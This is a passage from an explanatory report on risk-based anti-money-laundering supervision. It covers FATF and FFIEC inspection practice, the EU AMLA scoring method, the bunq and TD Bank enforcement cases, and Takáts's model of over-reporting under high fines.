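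The supervisor may draw on the bank's own risk assessment, but FATF wants it to keep an independent view. FATF also thinks the final rating should not depend purely on scores. If the supervisor has serious concerns, perhaps because the bank is expanding very fast or its owners seem happy to take risks, it should be able to raise the rating. This is sensible, but it means a bank can't work out its rating from its own figures.

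The supervisor then writes an inspection plan, usually for 12 or 24 months, which lists the banks it will visit, what it will examine and how many staff it needs. If it plans 12 inspections, it might use seven for the banks with the highest risk ratings. Two could cover a theme, such as how banks monitor transactions, which may bring in banks that otherwise look safe. It might pick one low-risk bank at random and keep two inspections in reserve for surprises, such as a whistleblower's tip. FATF does not expect supervisors to visit every low-risk firm on a fixed schedule, but it advises them not to exempt such firms from inspection altogether. By contrast, many of the largest American institutions have on-site examiners who inspect them continuously.

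Before visiting a bank, examiners ask it for documents. In the United States, they follow the *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual* (2020), which the country's bank regulators write together through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Examiners should tailor their request to the planned inspection instead of sending a standard list. They read the bank's risk assessment, audit reports and management's answers to earlier findings, and they download its recent suspicious activity and currency transaction reports from a Treasury database. If the bank's auditors were independent and covered the right risks, examiners may rely on that work and test less themselves.

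Examiners then test the bank's work. They might take 40 accounts opened in the past year and check that each file shows who owns the customer. They might also read a sample of alerts to see why staff dismissed them, or compare the bank's currency transaction reports with its list of large cash deposits. FATF also suggests live tests, in which the inspector names a customer and asks an employee to produce the risk rating and the documents that support it on the spot.

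Say that three of the 40 files lack proof of ownership. That is 7.5%, but with such a small sample the share among all new accounts could plausibly be from about 2% to 20% (the 95% confidence interval). That range assumes she picked the files at random. If she picked mostly high-risk customers, which is often the better use of her time, she learns little about the rest.

The examiner now has to decide whether the violations in the three files are isolated or systemic. FFIEC treats isolated violations as limited lapses within an otherwise adequate system, and they generally cause no serious concern. A systemic violation comes from a substantively deficient system or process, and examiners must bring it to the attention of the bank's board. To decide which kind they have found, examiners should consider the number of violations relative to the bank's total activity, whether they share a cause,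 and whether they come from one branch or several. FFIEC accepts that this is not an exact calculation, and even a few violations can be systemic if they are severe enough. If one new employee handled all three files, the examiner will probably call the violations isolated. If the bank's software lets staff skip the page on ownership, she has good reason to call them systemic.

Finally, the supervisor chooses a response, from a warning letter to a fine or the loss of the bank's licence. FATF wants it to consider what the weakness was, how long it lasted and how much risk it created. The supervisor may also be more lenient if it trusts management to fix the problem, so two banks with the same three files can face different consequences. FATF rejects "zero failure" at this stage too and says supervisors should avoid automatic penalties for weaknesses that barely affect risk, because firms that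 expect such penalties will go back to following rules. Afterwards, the supervisor checks that the bank has fixed the problem and updates the bank's rating for the next plan.

### Any form, as long as it is adequate

American regulators leave the form of the risk assessment almost entirely to the bank. FFIEC prescribes no method, format or list of risk categories. In its 2020 manual, it doesn't treat the assessment as a specific legal requirement, and it describes writing one down as "a sound practice". The law requires a compliance programme "reasonably designed" to meet the bank's duties, and a good risk assessment helps a bank to build one.

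A bank does not have to update its risk assessment on a fixed schedule. Greenberg Traurig's *FFIEC Updates Its Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual*, a law firm's summary of the 2020 changes, notes that the 2014 version of the manual called for an update at least every 12 to 18 months as sound practice. Since 2020, banks have been expected to update their assessments when their business changes, for example when they buy another bank or start selling a new product.

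Examiners check whether the bank has identified its risks across products, services, customers and locations, and then analysed them. FFIEC illustrates the second step with two banks that each send 100 international transfers a day. At one, about 90% are regular, well-documented payments for long-standing customers. At the other, 90% are one-off payments or payments for people without an account there. A bank that only counted its transfers would miss this difference.

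The manual also limits what examiners may criticise. They have no quota to enforce for suspicious activity reports, and should not criticise a bank solely because it files fewer than its peers. If a bank has an appropriate process for assessing risk and follows it, examiners should not object to its individual decisions unless those decisions affect the adequacy of some part of the compliance programme. That exception is large. An examiner who thinks the car exporter belongs in the high band can't object to that one rating, but she can argue that a scoring system which puts such exporters in the medium band makes the bank's monitoring inadequate.

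If a bank has no risk assessment, or an inadequate one, the examiners must write one themselves for the inspection. The FFIEC expects the examiners' version to be less comprehensive than one the bank would write, so an examiner who rejects a bank's assessment will often judge the bank against a less thorough one of her own.

In November 2021, regulators added a section on customers to the FFIEC's *BSA/AML Examination Manual* (2021). Under that section, examiners should assess how a bank evaluates customers according to their particular characteristics. A bank that rates every charity as high risk simply for being a charity would have to justify that to examiners.

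Many of these decisions depend on words that the examiner has to interpret. The table lists the main terms in the American manual and FATF's guidance, roughly in the order they come up.

| Decision | Wording | What the examiner has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Can the bank's audit replace some of her own tests? | "Adequate" independent testing (FFIEC) | How thorough the auditors had to be |
| How many files should she test? | A sample "commensurate" with the bank's risk profile (FFIEC) | Whether 20 files are enough, or 200 |
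| Does the bank understand its risks? | A "well-developed" assessment that "adequately" identifies them (FFIEC) | How much detail and evidence the bank needed |
| Are the controls good enough? | A "reasonably designed" programme (FFIEC); "adequate" mitigation, which varies from firm to firm (FATF) | Which further controls a reasonable bank would have had |
| How much risk may remain? | "Tolerable" residual risk (FATF) | Whether the bank should take on less risky business or spend more on controls |
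| Do the errors amount to a failure? | A "substantive" deficiency, or a "significant or egregious" violation (FFIEC) | How many errors count, or how bad a single one must be |
| What should the penalty be? | "Effective, proportionate and dissuasive" (FATF) | How much is enough to change the bank's behaviour |

These words do rule out some practices. A bank that sends thousands of transfers abroad every day and monitors none of them has inadequate controls under any interpretation. Most banks do far better than that, and whether their controls are adequate depends on who interprets the words. In 2026 American authorities proposed to limit this kind of judgement.

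### The EU's scoring method

The European Union is trying to standardise an earlier stage, the supervisor's own rating of each firm. As part of its 2024 anti-money-laundering package, all national supervisors are to score firms by one method, which is set out in AMLA's *Draft RTS on the assessment of the inherent and residual risk profile*. (Regulatory technical standards, or RTS, are detailed rules that become EU law once the European Commission adopts them.)

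The method is not yet in use. A 2024 directive gave AMLA until 10 July 2026 to send its draft to the Commission (European Union, 2024). AMLA published the final report in March 2026, according to A&L Goodbody's *AML reform progresses with final RTS on risk assessments* (2026). Under the draft, the rules would apply from 31 December 2027, and supervisors would then have nine months to score their firms for the first time. The draft covers only banks and other financial firms. The version for non-financial businesses, such as estate agents and lawyers, was still listed among the consultations in AMLA's *Regulatory instruments*, a progress list last updated on 4 September 2026.

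The supervisor begins with data about the firm, such as how many customers joined remotely last year. It turns the data into indicators, scores each one from 1 (lowest risk) to 4, and weights each from 1 to 5 by importance. Weighted averages of the indicators give scores for four categories, the same four that banks use to rate customers. A weighted average of the category scores then gives the inherent risk score. Categories with higher scores get more weight in this last average, so three low scores can't easily offset one high score.

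AMLA will set the thresholds and weights separately for each round, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose three indicators apply to the distribution channels of the bank that sends money home for migrants. Most new customers joined through an app, so remote onboarding scores 4, with a weight of 4. Few came through third parties, and almost none through third parties without anti-money-laundering supervision, so those two indicators score 1 each, with weights of 2 and 4. The category score is the weighted average, (4 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 2.20.

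Scores below 1.75 mean low risk, scores from 1.75 to below 2.5 medium, scores from 2.5 to below 3.25 substantial, and scores of 3.25 or more high. Suppose categories in these four bands get weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Category | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2.45 | 2 | 4.90 |
| Products and services | 3.10 | 3 | 9.30 |
| Countries | 3.60 | 4 | 14.40 |
| Distribution channels | 2.20 | 2 | 4.40 |
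| Total | | 11 | 33.00 |

The bank's inherent risk score is 33.00 / 11 = 3.00, which is substantial. With equal weights it would have been 2.84.

The supervisor scores the bank's controls on the same scale, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. This bank does not belong to a group, so six of the seven categories apply. Suppose it scores 1.50 each for governance, internal controls, risk assessment and sanctions, 2.20 for due diligence and 2.00 for transaction monitoring. With the same weights as before, its controls score is 14.40 / 8 = 1.80, which counts as good.

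If the controls score is worse than the inherent risk score, the residual risk equals the inherent risk. Otherwise it is the average of the two scores, which here is (3.00 + 1.80) / 2 = 2.40, or medium risk.

Now suppose inspectors find employees closing alerts without reading them. The supervisor may then raise the score for transaction monitoring, say from 2.00 to 3.00. The controls score becomes 19.40 / 9 = 2.16 and the residual risk becomes 2.58, so this one judgement moves the bank up a band, to "substantial". AMLA limits such adjustments to one band and requires supervisors to record their reasons.

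Under the averaging rule, a bank with the highest inherent risk, 4.00, and perfect controls still gets a residual score of 2.50, so its rating can never be better than substantial. That seems more realistic than the zero risk that subtraction can produce. A bank with an inherent score of 1.50 remains low-risk even with the worst possible controls. FATF, too, accepts that a bank with weak controls may not be high-risk if its business is safe, but warns that criminals may exploit the weakness over time.

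A substantial score helps the supervisor decide how closely to examine a bank, but it isn't a finding that the bank broke the law. The supervisor also learns little from the scores about the quality of the bank's own risk assessment. For that category, the supervisor collects the date the bank last approved its business-wide assessment, whether senior management approved it, when the bank last updated its assessment of customers, and how many customers are in each risk band. A worthless assessment would do well on most of these measures if senior management had approved it recently. AMLA acknowledges that automated scores can't reliably measure the quality of controls, and relies on inspectors and auditors to correct the scores.

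The EU and the United States also treat a bank's risk assessment differently at the start of the supervisory cycle. American examiners plan their inspection around the assessment if it is adequate. In the EU, AMLA's method does not rely on firms' own assessments of their risk. A European bank will therefore gain less from understating its risk, though it will still have to show inspectors how it reached its assessment.

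### How much supervisors differ

AMLA wants a common method because national supervisors rate firms so differently that the results can't be compared. Supervisors also ask for very different amounts of data, and a bank that operates in several EU countries has to satisfy several supervisors who want different information. AMLA expects most firms to supply no more than 100 to 150 data points under the new method, well below what most supervisors request today.

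The EBA, which drafted the method before AMLA took it over, had seen some of these differences in its reviews of how national authorities supervise banks, which began in 2019. In its first report, in February 2020, the EBA found that supervisors had put real work into the risk-based approach but had trouble turning their knowledge of risks into supervisory plans. Supervisors also found it hard to move from checking whether banks met a list of requirements to judging whether their controls worked.

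FATF has evaluated many more countries, and it grades them on results, which it calls immediate outcomes, as well as on their laws. In the evaluation round that began in 2013, Immediate Outcome 3 covered supervision, and Immediate Outcome 4 covered how well firms applied preventive measures such as due diligence and reporting. By 2021, according to FATF's guidance for supervisors, most of the 102 countries evaluated had a "moderate" grade for supervision, the second lowest of four. Risk-based supervision needed major or fundamental improvements in three-quarters of evaluations.

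Countries' laws generally did well on the technical requirements for supervision, but practice was worse. In a sample of 59 evaluations, only 24% of financial supervisors and 7% of supervisors of non-financial businesses had carried out an up-to-date risk assessment, so most were judging firms' risk assessments without a current one of their own. FATF found that supervisors with more resources and better tools did better, regardless of sector.

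In Britain, professional bodies supervise many lawyers and accountants, and a public office called OPBAS oversees those bodies. At the end of its first year, OPBAS found that 18% of the bodies had not fully identified the firms they were responsible for. They had done so by the end of 2019. One body inspected its 103 highest-risk firms at OPBAS's request and found widespread non-compliance. It then started a programme to supervise those firms more closely.

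These reviews show that the quality of supervision varies a lot. They don't show how often two competent examiners would disagree about the same bank, because none of them gave one bank's risk assessment to several supervisors and compared the verdicts. FATF's grades may also become less informative about supervision. In the round of evaluations that began in 2024, FATF grades supervision and firms' preventive measures together, with one grade for the financial sector and another for non-financial businesses. A poor grade will no longer show by itself whether the firms or their supervisors were at fault.

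FATF suggests two ways for an authority to make its ratings more consistent. Staff who don't supervise a bank can challenge the rating their colleagues gave it, or the authority can set up a panel that compares ratings across many firms. Over time, the panel's members learn how colleagues have treated similar problems at other firms. Neither method addresses differences between countries, and the bank may never hear what the panel concluded.

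### Discretion or fixed tests

Supervisors have good reason to want discretion, because firms differ and almost any fixed test will suit some of them badly. Suppose the law required every bank to put at least 5% of its customers in the high-risk band. A savings bank for pensioners would have to label low-risk customers as high-risk, while a private bank for foreign officials could stop looking for high-risk customers once it reached 5%. An examiner can interpret the same figure differently at each bank.

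Firms can also game a fixed test. If the test is when a bank last approved its risk assessment, the bank can approve the same document every January. Criminals may also learn from published tests, as some do from the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. An examiner with discretion can ask about a new laundering method as soon as she hears of it, and can tell a bank that its controls don't work even if it has met every formal requirement.

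A bank has to act before it knows how an examiner will use her discretion. In January it decides how many people to hire for monitoring. Two years later, an examiner decides whether that was adequate, perhaps after a scandal at another bank has changed how people see the risk. There is no set number the bank can ask for. Copying what passed at another bank may not help, because the bank may have a different examiner, or the same examiner with new priorities. Copying may also mean ignoring the knowledge of its own customers that was supposed to make the risk-based approach worthwhile.

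Discretion can also make supervisors too lenient. A supervisor that wants to avoid a fight with a large bank can accept weak controls as "reasonable", and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise. With a fixed test, anyone who sees the figures can tell whether the bank passed.

The case for discretion is stronger for some decisions in the table above than for others. An examiner needs some freedom to judge whether a bank's weights make sense, since that depends on its customers. She needs much less freedom to decide how many late reports make a violation systemic, and a supervisor could publish a rough figure for that without helping launderers much. Discretion is also justified only if examiners know things that a fixed test leaves out. In FATF's sample, about three-quarters of financial supervisors lacked an up-to-date assessment of the risks in their own sectors, so many of them may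 not have known enough to use discretion well.

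## What happens when a firm and its supervisor disagree about risk?

A bank that thinks its examiner has misjudged a risk usually gives in or tries to change the examiner's mind. Few banks go to court. The Dutch online bank bunq did, and in October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic regulation, ruled that the supervisor had failed to prove several breaches of the anti-money-laundering law.

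Both banks did less than their supervisors wanted, or did it differently. But bunq had a method it was willing to defend in court, while TD Bank admitted to gaps its own auditors had warned it about.

### Asking the customer or watching the payments

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, supervises the bank bunq. In November 2018 DNB examined how bunq applied its risk analysis in practice, and in July 2019 it formally instructed bunq to end a list of breaches. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a decision about a later fine, describes this history.

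The main dispute was over how a bank should find out why a customer wants an account. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, DNB demanded that bunq explicitly ask every new customer. bunq preferred to infer the answer from data. It used artificial intelligence for both due diligence and transaction monitoring, as the industry association Holland FinTech describes, and DNB thought these checks were inadequate.

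Each side had a reasonable argument. Suppose a bank asks a student opening an account what it is for. She will probably answer "everyday spending", and so will a student who plans to lend her account to a drug dealer. The answer is easy to give and the bank can't verify it. A normal pattern of payments is harder to fake for long, so if her payments look like other students', the bank has some reason to believe that she is using the account as they do.

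On the other hand, a bank that relies on monitoring payments knows little about a customer until some have gone through. It also has no statement from the customer to compare them with. If a student says she expects €900 a month and €40,000 arrives, any employee can see the mismatch. Without her answer, the bank depends on its software to flag the sum as unusual for a student.

Dutch law requires due diligence that enables the bank to establish the purpose of the relationship and monitor it continuously, but lets the bank choose the method. The tribunal therefore had to decide whether DNB could insist on its own method and, if not, what DNB had to prove instead.

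### What each side won

The tribunal ruled on 18 October 2022, almost four years after the examination. It went through the alleged breaches one by one.

| Point in dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|
| How bunq established the purpose and nature of the relationship | DNB had not proved a breach |
| Transaction monitoring | DNB had not proved a breach |
| A general duty in Dutch banking rules to control integrity risks | DNB had not proved a breach |
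| Identifying beneficial owners | Breach |
| Investigating the source of a customer's funds | Breach |
| Enhanced due diligence on politically exposed persons | Breach |
| DNB's demand for an outside validation and a statement from management | Not necessary to end the breaches |

The burden of proof decided the first three points. DNB had to show that bunq's checks failed to achieve what the law required, and bunq did not have to show that its method was the best available or as good as asking customers. Whoever bears that burden is likely to lose when nobody can measure how many launderers a method catches.

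A firm gains less when its supervisor fails to prove a case than when a tribunal approves the firm's method. The law firm Allen & Overy's summary, *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, describes the tribunal as having found bunq's way of establishing a customer's purpose acceptable, which helps any bank that wants to do the same. On transaction monitoring, the tribunal found only that DNB had brought too little evidence, and DNB could come back with more.

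The tribunal also left supervisors considerable power to challenge a bank's judgement. A supervisor that gives reasons may still object that a bank misjudged a customer and so missed the required result. DNB cites the ruling when it gives the example of a customer whose payslip shows a salary too small for the sums passing through the account. In that case the bank has to ask further questions, whatever method it uses.

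Both sides claimed to have won. bunq (2022) told its customers that day of a "historic" victory for modern technology. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) began with the breaches the central bank had proved. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the finance minister declined to comment because the ruling concerned a specific case, and left DNB to work out what it meant for supervision.

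DNB changed its approach to bunq. It accepted that how to design a monitoring system is primarily up to the bank. In its next case, it examined individual customer files to see whether each one showed an adequate check, and it made no comment on how bunq had set up its procedures and software.

### The second fine

DNB checked whether bunq had followed the 2019 instruction while the dispute over it was still before the courts. In June 2021 it told bunq that some breaches continued. In December it gave the bank a last chance to finish fixing them, and in spring 2022 it began a new examination.

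DNB chose 26 customer files for its review, and in September 2022 it added ten more recent ones, including four that bunq picked. DNB found the continuous check inadequate in 24 of the 36. According to bunq, eight of the ten recent files met the standard. If so, 22 of the 26 older files failed, which is a bad result for the bank but also suggests that its repairs were working.

On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million. The case covered January 2021 to May 2022 and was based on four of the files, all for customers bunq itself had rated high-risk. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), the bank had not followed up its alerts properly and could not show why it had reported some transactions but not similar ones. One of the four files was for a young customer whose payments were unusual for her age, yet the software had never produced an alert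 on her.

bunq answered with an objection of about 130 pages. DNB rejected it in October 2025, and the bank appealed to the courts in November. Until they rule, DNB's replies are only one party's view of the law, although it cites earlier judgments for several of them.

One of bunq's complaints was that the retail customer files DNB reviewed did not represent its customers as a whole. DNB's staff had chosen them with a statistical model that picks out unusual files by features such as transaction volume, the countries involved and the number of alerts. DNB replied that a risk-based supervisor ought to look where the risk is highest. That seems right, as long as nobody takes 24 out of 36 as an estimate for the whole bank. DNB didn't need such an estimate, because the duty applies to every customer.

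DNB went further and argued, citing a 2021 ruling, that shortcomings in a single file can be enough for a fine. This is hard to reconcile with FATF's rejection of "zero failure". A bank that handled 99% of its 1,000 high-risk customers well would still have ten bad files, and a model that searches for unusual files might well find some of them. If one bad file is enough, nearly every large bank is open to a fine, and only the supervisor's restraint protects it. DNB had found far more than one bad file in this case, and it acknowledged that no monitoring system could be watertight.

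bunq also argued that a missing note doesn't prove that a check wasn't done, and that record-keeping is a separate duty under another article of the law. DNB answered that the courts allow it to assume that a bank has handed over everything relevant in a file, which means that a gap in the records counts against the bank.

In June 2025 bunq explained for the first time that its analysts had reviewed alerts in batches, so some alerts had no individual assessment on record. It attached undated lists as evidence. DNB found that, for one of the customers, the reference numbers did not match those in the list of alerts bunq had supplied earlier. Many alerts from early 2021 also still had a provisional status in mid-2022, which bunq said allowed an analyst to wait for the customer's reply. DNB concluded that the monitoring was inadequate even if bunq's explanation was true.

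In principle the burden of proof hadn't changed since 2022, and DNB accepted that it had to establish the breach beyond reasonable doubt. But that is much easier when a supervisor may treat a missing explanation in a file as evidence. The bank has to record why it closed each alert at the time it does so, in a form that someone unfamiliar with the case can follow. bunq's victory let it choose its method but did little to reduce this work.

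DNB says that it judges results, but a result here is a file showing that the bank looked critically enough at the customer. DNB's case did not depend on whether any of the four customers had committed a crime. A bank with clever software and thin files can therefore fail this test even if it catches more launderers than its competitors. Neither side produced figures that would show whether bunq caught more.

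### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024 to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and to launder money. It never asked a court to approve its view of risk. The penalties, including regulatory settlements, came to about $3 billion. These facts come mainly from the account the US Department of Justice published with the plea.

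The bank's automated monitoring left out all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries most American wages and bill payments. It also left out most cheques and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, these exclusions covered 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion.

The percentage alone is not enough to judge the exclusion. Most of the money that moves through a retail bank is wages, rent and electricity bills, and a bank with a risk-based approach may well monitor these lightly. A defender of the exclusion could add that a domestic ACH payment comes from another American bank, which has a duty to check its own customer.

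That argument might justify a high threshold for alerts on a pensioner's account, but it can't easily justify ignoring a whole type of payment for every customer. TD Bank's exclusion covered all domestic ACH transfers, so the software ignored them even for customers the bank considered dangerous. A risk-based exclusion would have treated those customers differently from the ones the bank considered safe.

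A firm also needs to revisit such a judgement, because its customers and products change. From at least 2014 until late 2022, TD Bank added no new patterns for its monitoring software to search for. During that time it started to offer Zelle, a service for instant payments between individuals, without making sure that its monitoring covered those payments.

Prosecutors attributed the failures mostly to the bank's limits on spending. Executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which barred budgets from growing from year to year even though profits and risks did. The bank postponed or cancelled improvements to its controls to stay within budget, while federal regulators and its own internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring. It was also slow to act on risks it had recognised, letting more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already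 decided to close.

A bank may decide to spend less on monitoring payments that it has examined and found safe. TD Bank instead set its budget first and fitted its monitoring to it, so the authorities did not treat the gaps as a choice about risk. Writing an assessment afterwards could not have made that decision a judgement about its customers.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One deposited large amounts of cash and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. That network's scheme shows how weak the bank's controls were, but it is poor evidence about the ACH exclusion because the money came in as cash over the counter. The warnings are better evidence because they were about the monitoring itself and the bank had them at the time.

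### What the firm knew, and when

A supervisor always sees a file later than the bank did, and often knows more by then. bunq complained about this, saying that it was a gatekeeper, not a detective agency, and that its analysts had thousands of files and alerts to get through, while DNB's staff had studied four files in great detail.

Such a complaint can involve two kinds of hindsight. The examiner may know what happened later, for instance that police arrested the customer, though DNB did not rely on anything like that. The examiner also knows which file to open, which the analyst did not. A pattern that is plain to someone who spends a day on one customer may be invisible to someone who spends two minutes. DNB answered that analysts reviewing an alert must look at the customer as a whole, and that these customers already had a high risk rating. By giving them that rating, the bank had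 in effect already decided that they needed a longer review.

The Dutch tribunal dealt more precisely with the timing of knowledge on 24 June 2025, in a case about a tax adviser. Dutch tax advisers have due diligence duties much like a bank's. One of the adviser's clients, a car dealer, took cash payments of at least €10,000 on 21 occasions in 2018 and 23 in 2019. On 20 February 2020 the client mentioned in an email that an inspector had fined it €2,500 for breaking the anti-money-laundering law. The adviser asked whether the inspector thought everything was now in order. The client replied that it had worked hard on its protocols, and in May the adviser completed the client's 2018 accounts.

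The tribunal held that the adviser should have recognised the higher risk by 20 February at the latest, because the adviser knew by then about both the cash payments and the fine, which together were enough to show it. Judging the firm only on what it knew by that date is a fair way to limit hindsight.

The tribunal was stricter about what the adviser should have done next. The adviser argued that the law gave no framework for enhanced due diligence, and the lower court had accepted that firms may decide for themselves how to carry it out, but the tribunal found the duty clear enough. It said the adviser should have asked for copies of the client's reports of unusual transactions instead of trusting the client's word.

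That step may not have been possible. Affourtit, a lawyer who annotated the ruling in *Boete wegens overtreding van art. 8 Wwft* (2026), understands the logic but doubts whether the client was free to share the reports, given the strict secrecy around them. An adviser who read the law closely in 2020 could, for that reason, have decided not to request them.

The amount of the fine was just as hard to predict. The adviser's supervisor started at €265,000 and reduced it to €18,900 after an internal review. The tribunal, which makes its own assessment of the size of a fine, cut it to €2,500, the amount the client had paid for its own breaches. Affourtit objects that the tribunal simply adopted another authority's figure for a different offence by a different firm.

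Once a warning is on record, whether from an auditor, a regulator or the customer, a firm that does nothing about it or merely asks for reassurance has a very weak case. TD Bank and the tax adviser both had such warnings. Their examples offer much less guidance on the more common kind of disagreement, in which a firm had no warning and weighed ordinary facts in a way its supervisor disliked.

### Why so few disputes reach a court

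Going to court takes years, and the supervisor keeps supervising in the meantime, so a bank that wins may already have paid for most of what it objected to. bunq says that it built DNB's demands into its policies and customer files while still contesting them, including demands that the tribunal later found unsupported.

The bank also has to keep dealing with its supervisor, which will inspect it again and has a say in who may join its board. As bunq pointed out, a fine stays on the supervisory record of the directors who were in charge, so they have a personal reason to avoid a fight. Computable wrote in 2022 that other Dutch banks also had great trouble with the rules, but only bunq dared to contradict the supervisor.

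Most disagreements never become public. An examiner raises a concern, the bank changes its procedure, and neither publishes the letters. American regulators treat their examination reports as confidential, and a bank may not publish one without permission. Even DNB's published decision on bunq has the word "confidential" in place of names, some figures and several entire paragraphs.

Serious cases tend to end in a settlement. Techzine's *Bunq bank hit with €2.6M fine for insufficient money laundering monitoring* lists the large Dutch settlements, in which ING paid prosecutors €775 million in 2018 and ABN Amro paid €480 million in 2021. Rabobank refused to settle and may have to appear in court. A bank that settles knows what it will pay and avoids a trial, while the authorities collect the money without the risk of losing in court. However, a settlement leaves both sides without a reasoned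 judgment on the points that were in doubt.

bunq and DNB made a small bargain of this kind themselves. In August 2023 a Rotterdam court upheld several breaches behind two earlier fines but cut the fines sharply. Either side could have taken the case to the tribunal. On 7 September they spoke by telephone, and according to DNB each was willing to drop its appeal if the other did. The tribunal therefore never ruled on those fines. The two sides now disagree about the call as well. bunq claims that DNB promised not to punish anything that had happened before that day, and DNB says it promised only to talk first if it found new breaches of one rule on politically exposed persons.

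As a result, there are few precedents, and the published cases are mostly extreme ones, because those are the cases where authorities bring charges and banks can't refuse to settle. A compliance officer can learn from the TD Bank papers that monitoring 8% of transaction volume is too little when auditors have complained for years, but not whether 80% would be enough. Published penalties also describe only failures, since a supervisor that finds a risk assessment adequate has no reason to issue a decision explaining why.

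The rulings that exist come from unusual litigants, such as a young technology bank defending its method and a tax adviser contesting a fine of €18,900. They settle who must prove a breach and when a warning counts. The 2022 ruling on asking about an account's purpose comes closest to establishing how much checking is enough for an ordinary customer, but it covers only one question on an application form.

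## Why would an unclear standard make firms do too much, or too little?

A bank employee is reviewing an alert on the account of a florist who deposited an unusual amount of cash in the week of Mother's Day. She is almost sure that he is honest, but she still has to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report.

Filing would cost the bank about $150 in staff time. She puts the chance that the florist launders money at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the authorities would then find out and penalise the bank for not reporting him at 1 in 100, so the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. The penalty, with legal fees and lost business, could be $50 million, so not filing has an expected cost of $50,000,000 / 100,000 = $500. Because this is more than the cost of filing, she files the report even though she thinks the florist is innocent.

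With these invented figures, filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty is above 3 in a million. If 1 in 1,000 of the bank's customers launder money, it would have reason to report even a customer picked at random. The bank's calculation leaves out the effects on the investigator, who has to read the report, and on the florist, whose risk rating may go up because of it.

The same reasoning can lead the bank to close the florist's account. Suppose the account earns the bank $300 a year and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of the $50 million loss. The expected loss is $500 a year, which is more than the account earns, so the bank closes it. A $100 review that halved the risk would not change the decision, because the review and the remaining risk would together cost $350. A property developer who is ten times as risky has an expected cost of $5,000, but the bank will keep him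 if his account earns $20,000. Under the European guidelines, banks must not let profit influence a customer's risk rating. In this example, profit influences what the bank does with the rating, so the bank drops the florist even though he is the safer customer.

### Why higher fines can bury the useful reports

If every bank reasons like this, investigators get many reports on ordinary businesses such as florists. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2011) showed how fines that are too high can make reports useless. He named the problem after the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

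The version he circulated earlier, Takáts (2006), models a bank, a government and a single transfer of money. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the money is criminal. It then reports the transfer or stays silent, but it can't tell the government how suspicious the transfer looked. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transfers, and fines the bank if it proves laundering in an unreported one.

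The bank pays no fine for reporting an honest customer. Takáts mentions that a bank once falsely reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. The government also can't limit fines to cases where the bank unreasonably failed to report a customer, because nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time.

To see how the model works, take 11,200 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and a signal that is right 90% of the time.

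| Signal | Laundering | Honest | Total | Share laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 90 | 1,110 | 1,200 | 7.5% |
| Looks ordinary | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| All transfers | 100 | 11,100 | 11,200 | 0.9% |

Monitoring costs $20 per transfer and a report costs $150. The government uncovers 1% of the laundering that banks don't report. (In the full model the government chooses this rate, but a fixed rate is enough to show the effect of the fine.)

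If the bank monitors everything and reports the 1,200 suspicious transfers, it spends $404,000. It then avoids possible fines on 90 laundering transfers, an average of 0.9 fines at a 1% discovery rate. Monitoring saves money only if each fine is more than $404,000 / 0.9, or about $449,000. If the fine is smaller, the bank doesn't monitor at all.

With a higher fine, the bank monitors and reports the suspicious transfers, as the government wants. But once the fine passes $15 million, the expected fine for not reporting even an ordinary-looking transfer, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a fine, is more than $150. The bank then reports all 11,200 transfers, and investigators learn nothing from a report because every transfer has one. In Takáts's model, a very high fine is therefore worse than no fine, because prosecutions fall back to the level they would have reached with no reports,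 while society still pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

A fine that gets the bank to monitor without reporting everything exists only if

*m* ≤ (1 − *α*)(2*δ* − 1)*c* / (1 − *δ*),

where *m* is the cost of monitoring a transfer, *c* the cost of a report, *α* the share of transfers that are laundering and *δ* the probability that the signal is right. In words, a report has to cost the bank enough, compared with monitoring, to discourage it from reporting everything. The signal also has to be good. If it is hardly better than a coin toss, the right-hand side is close to zero.

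With the numbers above, the right-hand side is about $1,189, well above the $20 cost of monitoring. Cheaper reporting can make the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report to $2, the right-hand side would fall to about $16. The bank would then report everything once the fine passed $200,000, but would not start monitoring until the fine reached about $252,000, so no fine would make it both monitor and report selectively.

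Takáts suggested three remedies for debate. The government could lower the fine, give banks with a good reporting record a safe harbour (a period in which it won't fine them), or charge a fee for each report. With a $50 million fine, a fee of just over $350 would stop the bank from reporting the florist, but not a suspicious-looking transfer, which carries an expected fine of $37,500. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group, so that they paid no more overall.

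Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, which sounds backwards. He reasoned that a government facing greater harm will investigate more on its own, which already puts more pressure on the bank. If the government uncovered 2% of unreported laundering instead of 1%, a fine of $7.5 million, instead of $15 million, would be enough to make the bank report everything. For this reason, he thought the higher fines under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 could have been an understandable mistake.

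The remedies require the government to know roughly where the thresholds lie. In the example, the workable fines range from $449,000 to $15 million, which leaves a lot of room for error. But a real government knows neither the discovery rate nor how good the bank's signal is.

### Too much care, or too little

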